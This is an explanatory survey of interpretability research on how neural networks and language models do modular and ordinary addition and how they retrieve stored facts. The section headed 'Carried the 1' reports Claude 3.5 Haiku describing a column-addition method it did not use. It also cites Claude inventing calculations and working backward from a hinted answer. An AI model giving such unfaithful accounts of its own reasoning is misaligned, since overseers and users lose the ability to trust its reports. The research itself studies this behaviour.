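3. Score every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle of one step. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

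With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbors of the right answer would score 0.998, so the right answer would barely win. The network therefore uses several circles at once. On circle k, each step covers k/113 of a full turn, so w_k = 2πk/113. The final score adds up the circles:

score(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where the α's are fixed weights. The right answer gets the top score on every circle, while a wrong answer that does well on one circle tends to do worse on others. If all five weights were 1, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

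This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

### What formed before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two measures to track how much the network had relied on them earlier in training. Restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies contribute to the scores, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. It stays low if the network has memorized the answers and rises if the network depends on the Clock.

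| Passes through the training data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorized the training sums without using the five frequencies. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary loss on both training and held-out sums stayed flat. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The network lost its memorized answers, and its performance on held-out sums suddenly improved. |

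So the general circuit was forming for thousands of passes before it made any visible difference. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, probably caused the change, because the Clock needs smaller weights than the memorized answers do. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks did not grok.

A tester who saw only the wrong answers midway through training would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned nothing general. This mistake is like the one about the biography classifier, whose gender features masked what it had learned about professions. But the researchers could not have used the two measures to predict when the jump would come, because both depend on frequencies they found in the finished network.

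### The Pizza

The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention makes this possible because a head multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on the tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention weights in some of them so that both numbers always received equal weight. These networks could only add the two points together before their neurons processed the result, but they still learned to get every sum right.

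Adding two points and halving the result gives their midpoint. For 8 and 6 on the clock face, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). In general,

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part after the multiplication sign is a direction that depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The part before it depends only on their difference and sets how far the midpoint is from the center. For 8 and 6, the direction is 210°, or 7 o'clock. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on the line from 7 o'clock through the center to 1 o'clock. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza.

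To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Twice 210° is 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Doubling the angle at the other end of the line, 30°, also gives 60°. Neurons can do this without multiplying the two inputs, because they can easily compute absolute values and

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The approximation is rough, so real networks combine many such terms. One network that the researchers took apart used 44 neurons for a single circle. The resulting score is

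|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two numbers. On one 12-hour circle, the formulas give these scores to the right answer, 2:

| Sum | Hours apart | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the method's weakness. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, so the Pizza can't distinguish the two pairs even though the first adds up to 2 and the second to 4. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 100% with all six.

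### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared this network with one that had ordinary attention, in four ways:

- They measured whether a small change to the first number's point affects the scores in the same way as a small change to the second's. It should in a Pizza, which adds the points before doing anything else, but generally not in a Clock. The similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.
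- They measured how far the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (only on the distance) to 1 (not at all). The results were 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.
- They removed all but one circle. The network with fixed attention then failed completely at certain distances, while the other network's accuracy did not vary with distance.
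- They fitted both formulas to the scores that the fixed-attention network produced from single circles. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%.

The researchers then trained many networks with attention strengths ranging from fixed to ordinary. Weak attention mostly produced Pizzas, and strong attention mostly produced Clocks. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks, perhaps because their neurons can do more of the computation. After several tries, the researchers even got a Pizza from a very wide network with ordinary attention.

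Many networks fit neither description. Among the one-layer networks that got every held-out sum right, only about 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the study does not explain how they compute the sums.

### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later challenged the idea that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10,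 the only one on both lists.

On this account, each circle provides a clue of this kind by giving more weight to a group of answers spaced at roughly regular intervals, and the right answer is the one that gets more weight from every circle. The theorem requires a modulus that can be factored, such as 91, which is 7 times 13. The networks can only approximate it with the moduli 59 and 113, which are prime. The researchers proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention. When they trained networks to add modulo 66, which is not prime, all the designs tended to learn frequencies that give exact groups.

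This account allows real differences between the Clock and the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of connections in the same order but store their lists differently. The disagreement so far is partly about the meaning of "algorithm". McCracken and colleagues use the word for the strategy of the whole network, whereas earlier researchers used it for the computation on a single circle.

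Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. In a Clock, the neurons should receive points on a circle, with all input pairs that have the same sum at the same point. In a Pizza, they should receive midpoints spread over a disc. The researchers downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong's team had published and found the disc in both. They then trained 703 networks of each design. Networks with fixed and ordinary attention looked almost the same by their measures, while networks that received the two points side by side, without adding them, formed a doughnut-shaped surface.

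Their own data suggest that this claim is slightly too strong. When they repeated Zhong and colleagues' first two measurements, the results for fixed and ordinary attention overlapped, but the difference between the groups was much too large to be due to chance. They also found that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond partly to the sum itself, as a Clock's neurons would. Zhong and colleagues had seen a Pizza-like pattern appear early in one such network's training and then fade. Perhaps both designs rely on midpoints, and ordinary attention adds a varying amount of Clock-like computation.

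*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) explains how simpler networks, without attention, get exact answers from unreliable neurons. Each neuron follows a cosine wave with one frequency and its own starting point, and gives a noisy signal by itself. The starting points are spread evenly around the circle, so the errors cancel when the network adds the signals, much as in a majority vote. Othello-GPT's A4 neuron also needed other parts of the network to correct it, but here a single short formula describes all the neurons, which makes it much easier to call the whole computation one algorithm.

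### What makes two algorithms the same?

Computer scientists have no agreed test for whether two algorithms are the same. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition could capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, but the modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Starting from 48 and 18, Euclid would go from 48 to 30 to 12, while the modern version goes straight to 12. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, yet the modern one takes fewer steps and requires the ability to divide. A programmer who cares about speed may therefore consider them different algorithms, while a mathematician who wants the idea for a proof may consider them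 the same.

Their other main argument is that small changes add up. Quicksort, a common way to sort a list, begins by choosing one item and comparing the rest with it. One variant chooses the middle value of three items. Using five or seven items instead hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But if the number grows to include the whole list, finding the middle value is nearly as hard as sorting, and the result no longer looks like quicksort. If each version is the same algorithm as the next, the first and last should be the same too, but they don't seem to be.

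Zhong and colleagues' experiments provide a similar chain. Strengthening attention in tiny steps can lead from a typical Pizza to a typical Clock, and the researchers suspect that some networks in between use one method on some circles and the other on the rest. There may be no exact boundary between the two algorithms, even if the networks at either end differ.

*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extreme ways to avoid the problem of deciding when two programs share an algorithm. One is to count every program as its own algorithm, so any two networks with different weights would run different algorithms. The other is to count all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm, so two networks with identical behavior would run the same algorithm by definition.

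*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a test between these extremes. It measures how similar two networks' internal representations are, without requiring a description of either algorithm. This could help with networks that nobody has reverse-engineered, such as the ones that arrange numbers along lines. But similarity comes in degrees, so researchers must still decide how much is enough for their purpose.

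For modular addition, the account based on remainders is enough to explain why several circles together identify the right answer. But predicting which sums would fail first if the network lost some of its circles requires knowing whether the scores depend on the distance between the two numbers.

### Adding, and adding by a particular method

None of this affects the claim that the networks can add. Zhong and colleagues kept only networks that got every held-out sum right, and Nanda and colleagues' finished network had a loss on held-out sums too low for even one wrong answer. Researchers can check the whole addition table, so there is no untested sum on which a shortcut might fail. The network can therefore add modulo 113 whether it runs a Clock, a Pizza or something nobody has described, unless the ability requires a particular kind of mechanism. The question of whether it does also arises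 for a network that has merely memorized the table.

The claim is also narrow. The network cannot add 113 to anything because it cannot take that number as an input. The large language model Llama-3.1-8B is more versatile. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes it using one addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months and weekdays.

The claim that a network adds by the Clock method is separate from the claim that it adds correctly. Correct answers don't favor the Clock method over the Pizza method, because both produce the same answers. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which method the network uses, however many sums they try.

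The networks also give a score to every possible answer. In a Pizza network, the correct answer tends to win by less when the two input numbers are nearly opposite on an important circle. Zhong and colleagues' distance measure uses only these scores, so an observer could calculate it without seeing any weights or activations. The measure would often indicate which kind of network produced the scores, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that it doesn't always. Since the networks give the same answers with different scores, how much of the method is hidden from outside depends on whether the scores count as behavior.

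## How do language models add numbers?

Unlike Zhong's and Nanda's networks, which learned only modular addition, language models pick up ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers at first considered mainly two explanations for how they do it. A model might have learned a general algorithm, such as the column addition children learn at school, in which you add the last digits, carry the 1 if there is one, and repeat one column to the left. Or it might have memorized sums from its training text. If a model used column addition, we could say that it can add numbers of any length it can take in, but we could claim much less if it had memorized sums.

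*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes tiny transformers, trained from scratch, that add with near-perfect accuracy by calculating which columns produce a carry. But only 7% of the 180 language models surveyed in the same paper could add reliably, so training on general text does not dependably produce this algorithm.

### Finding the neurons that add

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models do arithmetic (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3). They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300, and analyzed the ones the models got right. These models treat each of these numbers as a single token, so they produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

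To find the parts of a model that matter, the researchers ran a problem through it but replaced one part's activations with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They considered a part important if the swap made the original problem's answer less probable or the other problem's answer more probable. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Blocks of neurons in the second half of the network then compute the answer there.

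The team checked this circuit by replacing all activations outside it with averages. The right answer kept about 96% of its score, on a scale where 0 is the score after averaging the whole network. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

Next, the researchers recorded how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and compared the results with simple rules. They assigned a rule to a neuron if at least 60% of the problems that the rule covers were among those that activated the neuron most. The main kinds of rule were:

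- **Range:** a number or the answer lies in a certain interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainder:** a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder, as all even numbers do when divided by 2.
- **Digit pattern:** a number or the answer has certain digits in certain places, such as an 8 at the end.
- **Equal numbers:** the two numbers are the same, which in subtraction makes the answer 0.

About 91% of the important neurons fitted at least one rule. Neurons with rules about the answer tend to raise the scores of matching answers directly, while those with rules about one of the two numbers often pass information to later neurons instead.

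### Working out 87 + 177

Nikankin and colleagues list addition neurons for the smaller Llama, and four of them have rules that fit the sum 87 + 177 = 264.

| Layer | The neuron's rule | How it applies to 87 + 177 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Either number is below 100 | 87 is |
| 17 | Either number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 | Both do, so the answer must leave 4, which means that it ends in 4 or 9 |
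| 31 | The answer is between about 240 and 300 | 264 is, but the neuron gives its largest boost to 250 through 259 |
| 31 | The answer has a 6 in the tens place, especially if it ends in 64 | 264 does, but the neuron boosts 263 more |

No neuron in the table favors 264 over every other answer, but together their rules nearly determine the answer. The range and the tens digit leave only 260 to 269, the remainders narrow these to 264 and 269, and the preference for 64 favors 264. In the real network, many more neurons contribute, and a neuron sometimes fails to respond to a sum that its rule covers.

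If rules like these produce the answers, deleting a rule's neurons should mainly harm the problems it covers. The researchers deleted each rule's neurons and tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covered and 100 that it did not. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on the others. The drop was only partial because several rules support each answer. Deleting neurons from many of the rules that covered a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number of neurons whose rules did not cover it. In Pythia, deleting 25 neurons per layer whose rules covered the problem reduced accuracy almost to zero.

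This is strong evidence that the model depends on a bag of heuristics, but it does not show exactly how much of the accuracy comes from them. The 96% figure covers the whole circuit, including the attention heads and the neurons that fit no rule. The researchers also chose the kinds of rule by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that the model may divide up the task in ways people would not recognize.

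The finding rules out both memorization and column-by-column addition as the main explanation for these short sums. A neuron that responds to any answer between 150 and 180 is not a memorized sum, and nothing in the circuit resembles working through columns. The finding also helps explain the model's errors. More neurons fit the problems it got wrong than the problems it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. The smaller Llama was right on 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications in this range, so it is fair to say that it can usually add numbers up to 300, but the mechanism gives no reason to extend that claim to numbers of any length.

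### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described similar models differently. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right with some instructions added to the prompt, compared with 23% on Nikankin and colleagues' problems, which had larger numbers and came without instructions.

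They began with how the models represent a single number. In GPT-J, part of the representation changes steadily as the number grows, like a position on a line. Other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, like positions on circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalized helix. It describes a number a with nine values:

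a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the circle for T = 10, for example, 36 and 56 share a position because they end in the same digit.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers gave it an addition problem and replaced the activations for the first number with a helix fitted to a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the different number's real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

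Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock method, which Nanda and colleagues had found in a small transformer. To add 36 and 59 on the circle for T = 10, the model would add their angles, 216° and 324°. The total is 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. The line and the other circles would supply the rest of the answer. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the equals sign, neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

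The evidence is better for the helices than for the Clock. The researchers could not isolate the computation that turns two helices into one. A model that found 95 by some other method, and then represented it like any other number, would also have a helix for 95. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama than in the other two models, and helices described what the models use for multiplication and division less well.

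### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the representation those neurons take as input. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 8 is responding to a position on the circle for T = 10. A neuron that responds to a range of numbers can rely on the line or on part of the largest circle. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas built from the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Neurons that seem to implement unrelated heuristics can therefore share one orderly representation, much as Othello-GPT's local rules share one representation of the board.

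Researchers still disagree about the step that nobody has isolated. It could be one operation that works the same way for every pair of numbers, as the Clock account implies, or many partial rules whose combined output happens to lie on a helix.

Different models may also add in different ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch to add. If a model writes its answer in several tokens, it has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations emerge. If the answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and the representation that emerges depends on the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

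### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, followed a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku. As in the study of its rhymes, they approximated the model's computation with features that people can interpret. They found several paths running in parallel, of which two are the easiest to follow:

- On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
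- On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. In column addition, the carried 1 makes the answer 95 instead of 85. Here the rough size takes the place of the carry, because 85 is too far from 92.

The last-digit path includes a feature that responds to the pair "ends in 6, ends in 9", like one entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums. A bit of algebra shows why a network needs such a step. Suppose a single unit adds a contribution f from the first number to a contribution g from the second and responds if the total is positive. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then

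[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] > 0.

Rearranging the same four terms gives

[f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)] > 0,

so the unit must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although neither makes 5. No single unit can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The network first has to detect particular combinations and then pool them.

Interventions supported the traced paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added final digits of 9 and 9 but kept the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is not exact. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path.

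The model also uses these features in text without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, the year the model was about to write. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A memorized answer to "36+59=" could not explain this. The trace therefore supports crediting the model with a broader ability than the test question does, since the model can also add when it has to infer the numbers from context.

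### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the computation of 95 again in this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths.

According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until it predicted the right numbers. Training did not require the explanation to match the computation.

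The trace shows that Haiku did not carry a 1 in this case, although it said it did. This is also a reason to doubt similar reports about mental arithmetic, because the model would probably have described column addition whatever method it had used. The reply is still good evidence that Haiku can describe column addition correctly. The trace does not cast doubt on Haiku's ability to add, since the evidence for that is its answers. This was one question to one model, so it does not establish how reliable self-reports are on other subjects.

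Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer can affect it, because the model reads them in later forward passes, but they can still mislead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude's written working for the square root of 0.64 matched its internal features, which included the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

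### Other wordings, longer sums and multiplication

Later studies tested whether these findings extend beyond short, bare sums. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as stories. The form strongly affected accuracy, with the 8-billion-weight model getting 75% of multiplications right as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as stories. Yet many of the same neurons were important in all three forms.

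The researchers then took problems that a model solved in one form but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful pass into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from a shared circuit being in the wrong state. But they copied activations from the later layers, where a successful pass is already producing its answer, so they may have just copied the answer. The evidence that the neurons do the same job in each form is also mixed, since only 54% of the shared addition neurons and 20% of the shared multiplication neurons fitted exactly the same kinds of rule in all three forms.

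Carrying is again a problem in longer sums because column addition runs from right to left, while language models write from left to right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes many of their errors to this conflict. Before writing the first digit, a model has to anticipate any carry from columns it has not yet written.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers and writes the answer one digit at a time. They found that its activations reflect a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. For the hundreds digit, the carry potential is

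14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

Rounding down gives the true carry, 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6 and the answer is 651. A model that estimates 1.51 slightly wrongly will still carry 1. But if the true value is 0.98 and the model estimates 1.01, it will carry 1 when it should carry nothing, and the digit will be one too high. The model's errors clustered near such thresholds. Using probes, the researchers could often read the correct digit from the activations even when the model wrote a wrong one, and they used this kind of information to correct some errors. This model has something like a carry, but it estimates it instead of computing it column by column.

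Multiplication is harder still, because each digit of the answer can depend on many smaller products. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* reports that models given standard extra training on multiplication correctly multiplied two four-digit numbers less than 1% of the time. The researchers attribute the failure to the models having no way to store intermediate results and retrieve them later.

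### From one forward pass to long reasoning

A model that writes out its working can store intermediate results in the text. It can multiply by one digit at a time, write down each partial product and add them at the end. It can also add columns from right to left and record every carry, so that each forward pass has to handle only a few digits. Heuristics that are unreliable for a ten-digit sum in one pass may be almost perfectly reliable for 8 + 7 + 1. The model can then check its result, try another method or run a program.

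For this reason, findings about a single pass through a small model are weak evidence about the limits of current AI systems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

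The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows, however the system found it, so confidence in that proof does not depend on the model's test record or its account of its own reasoning. The methods that exposed the two paths for 36 + 59 are far from able to trace how the system found the proof. When Anthropic published the addition trace in 2025, its researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and they captured only a fraction of the computation.

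## Does a language model that states a fact know it?

A language model can work out 36 + 59 without having seen the sum before, but it can't calculate which city the Space Needle is in. It has to learn that from text during training and retrieve it later. If it answers "Seattle", people say it knows where the Space Needle is.

When we say a person knows a fact, we expect more than one right answer from them. They should also recognize the fact in other words, combine it with other facts and answer questions that reverse it. Language models meet some of these expectations much better than others, and the way they retrieve facts helps explain why.

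### How a model retrieves a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the activations that matter most when GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, completes a factual sentence. Their method, causal tracing, compares three kinds of forward pass on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
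2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model now has poor information about the subject, so "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the saved activations for one token at one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, those activations carry information that the model needs.

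The researchers repeat the last step for every token and layer, and measure each effect as

P("Seattle" in the restored run) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run).

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject's name (the fragment "le" for the Space Needle) at one middle layer recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the contribution from the blocks of neurons there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The model therefore seems to look up the subject in its middle layers, mainly with its neurons, as soon as it has read the whole name.

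Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the answer gets from there to the end of the prompt. They used prompts that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and found three steps:

1. Blocks of neurons in the early and middle layers add information about the subject to the vector of its last token. When the researchers translated this vector for "Iron Man" into the words it most favored, they got "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark", among others.
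2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to pick the right attribute out of the subject's vector, here "Apple".

Interventions supported each step. Switching off the neurons in ten early layers for the subject's last token removed about 88% of the related words from its vector, while switching off attention there removed less than 30%. Blocking information from the subject to the prompt's last token in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The attention heads also had to select the answer, because before they acted it ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's vector favored.

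This account is incomplete, because GPT-2 XL stores some facts in its attention heads as well as in its neurons. Attention extracted the right answer, ranking it first at some layer, for 68.2% of the prompts. In about 30% of these extractions, a head's own weights already linked the subject to the answer.

### Changing a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts. They treated a block of neurons as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activity that a subject's name produces, and the block's output weights W turn it into a value v, a vector with information about the subject:

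Wk = v.

They searched for a value v′ that would make the model answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. They then changed W so that the same key produced v′, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible.

After the edits, the new answer was more probable than the true one in GPT-2 XL in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. The edits had little effect on similar subjects, for which the true answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. An edit to a single memorized sentence would be unlikely to have such effects.

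Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that the success of these edits does not confirm that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at several layers. If tracing reveals the best place to edit, edits at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

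Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that it stored the fact beforehand. Their result weakens claims about where a model stores a particular fact. It does much less to weaken the claim that the model retrieves facts by looking up the subject, because that claim rests on separate interventions.

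### Facts that work in only one direction

If a model stores a fact under its subject, it may have trouble when a question gives the description and asks for the subject. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this with invented people the model could not have read about. They gave GPT-3 extra training on sentences that stated each fact in only one order. Some put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had 30 facts, each worded 30 ways. They then tested the model with new wordings in both directions.

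| Order in training | Right answers in the same order | Right answers in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Scoring is unlikely to explain the reverse results, because the model, when given a description, assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training sentences. Larger models, more data and additional facts shown in both orders did not help.

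Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent from each of these pairs and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A model that could use these facts in both directions should have scored close to 100% on the second test, since GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly in every pair.

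This experiment is less controlled than the one with invented people. The researchers did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its later training may have taught it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama models without that later training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

One-way retrieval would produce this pattern. The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" starts the lookup at the film, but training has stored the fact under Daphne Barrington. Similarly, a phone book lists the owner of 555-0134, but the owner is hard to find from the number because the book is sorted by name. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that their edits worked in only one direction, so changing a fact both ways took two edits.

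The training objective explains why the lookup is one-way. When a model trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the algorithm makes the description more probable after her name. Nothing rewards the model for making her name more probable after the description. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove what follows from this in a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose it learns who several women's husbands are, including that Alice's husband is Bob. Asked for Bob's wife, it gives every woman the same score:

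score(Alice) − score(any other woman) = 0.

This matches what happened in GPT-3, where the right name did no better than a random one.

The models can infer "B is A" from "A is B", so a lack of this ability doesn't explain their trouble. When Berglund and colleagues put invented facts in the prompt, after three worked examples, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed at least 96.7% of them. With the whole fact in the prompt, a model can presumably copy the name from beside the description. Small models can still fail at this task. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 strongly preferred a wrong name when it had to reverse a father-and-son relation stated in its prompt.

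### Causes and remedies

The tie in Ma and colleagues' proof depends on training with facts in one direction only. But real models read many facts in both directions, so they might have learned the general rule that facts are reversible. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) asked why they don't. They trained ordinary transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in one direction, then tested the missing direction. When each person was represented by a single symbol, the models learned to reverse facts. After training on 50,000 people, the models scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means always ranking the right answer first.

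Real names consist of several tokens, and many people share parts of their names. Wang and Sun propose two reasons why this makes reversal hard to learn from ordinary text. First, a model uses its lower layers to represent a person it has just read about and its upper layers to represent a person it is about to name, and nothing ensures that it connects the two representations. Second, similar names activate overlapping neurons, so learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. On this account, transformers can still learn reversal in principle.

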